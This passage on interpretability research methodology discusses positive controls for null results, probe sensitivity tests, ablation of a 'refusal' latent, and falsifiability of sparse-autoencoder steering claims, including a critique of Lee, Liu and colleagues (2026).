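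Before looking for effects earlier in the reasoning, they required the method to change the answer when applied just before the model gave it. It changed none of 400 answers. Zero out of 400 would have been strong evidence that such changes were rare if the method had worked. Because it failed this check, they called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion. The edit did reach the model, since it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere. Checking only that something changed would therefore not have been enough to show that the method could change answers.

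They also tested how weak a signal another of their probes could detect. They added a known signal for the final answer to the activations at different strengths and retrained the probe each time:

| Added signal | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| 3% of full strength | 24.9% |
| 10% of full strength | 31.7% |
| Full strength | 97.5% |

Chance was 18.6%. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, though the model might encode its answer in some other way. On a second set of puzzles, the probe stayed at chance with 10% of the signal (17.7%, against 17.3%), so its failure to find the final answer there doesn't rule out a signal that weak.

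The same idea would work for latent ablation:

1. Take harmless requests and add two units of the "refusal" direction. The latent's reading and the probability of refusing should both rise.
2. Ablate the latent on the altered activations. The probability should fall back.
3. Repeat with smaller amounts to find the smallest push that the ablation reliably undoes.

A null result on ordinary refusals is informative only if the second step succeeds. It is then evidence that any contribution through this latent is no larger than the smallest push detected, provided that the latent's readings are also right on those refusals. It still doesn't rule out a route through other latents or the residual, or compensation elsewhere in the model.

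A null result can also be unclear even when the intervention works as intended. In a later exploratory test, Han and colleagues took the activation from just before the model named one candidate and replaced it with one from just before it named another. The next name changed as intended in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without an intervention. They declined to conclude that the final answer was insensitive to the swap, because they hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

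### Claims that could turn out false

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations of a model's internals could help to evaluate and debug it, but only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that a targeted test could in principle prove wrong. They think many current causal interpretations fall short, for these reasons:

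- An intervention often affects several behaviours, so the role of the feature is unclear.
- The same intervention doesn't reliably have the same effect on similar inputs.
- Several different features can seem to control one behaviour, with no principled way to say which is the real cause.

SAE steering is their main example. They cite a refusal feature, identified from chat-formatted text, that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. But they also report that promoting latents related to regular expressions (a notation for searching text) improved a model's performance on code that needed such expressions.

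The evidence on side effects supports their first two complaints, but these show that the claims are false, not that they are unfalsifiable. A loss of general ability refutes the claim that a direction affects only refusal, and inconsistent effects refute the claim that a direction always does the same thing.

Their third complaint is closer to a failure of falsifiability, since an experiment can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same result. Lee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to male doctors in data where all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so it could represent either "doctor" or "man". Researchers can separate the two by testing inputs for which the explanations predict different responses, such as a text about a female doctor.

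A bigger danger for SAE research is that every failure can be explained away. When an ablation does nothing, researchers can blame the encoder or a backup component. When steering has strange effects, they can blame the dictionary or the steering strength. Any of these explanations may be right, but researchers who can choose one after seeing the result never have to give up the original claim.

Researchers can address this by stating beforehand what result would count against their claim. For example, a researcher might predict that on 200 new harmful requests where the "refusal" latent's activation is at least 2, ablating it will lower the refusal rate by at least 20 percentage points, and by more than equal-sized edits along 20 other directions do. If the positive control works and the refusal rate falls by only 3 points, the prediction is wrong.
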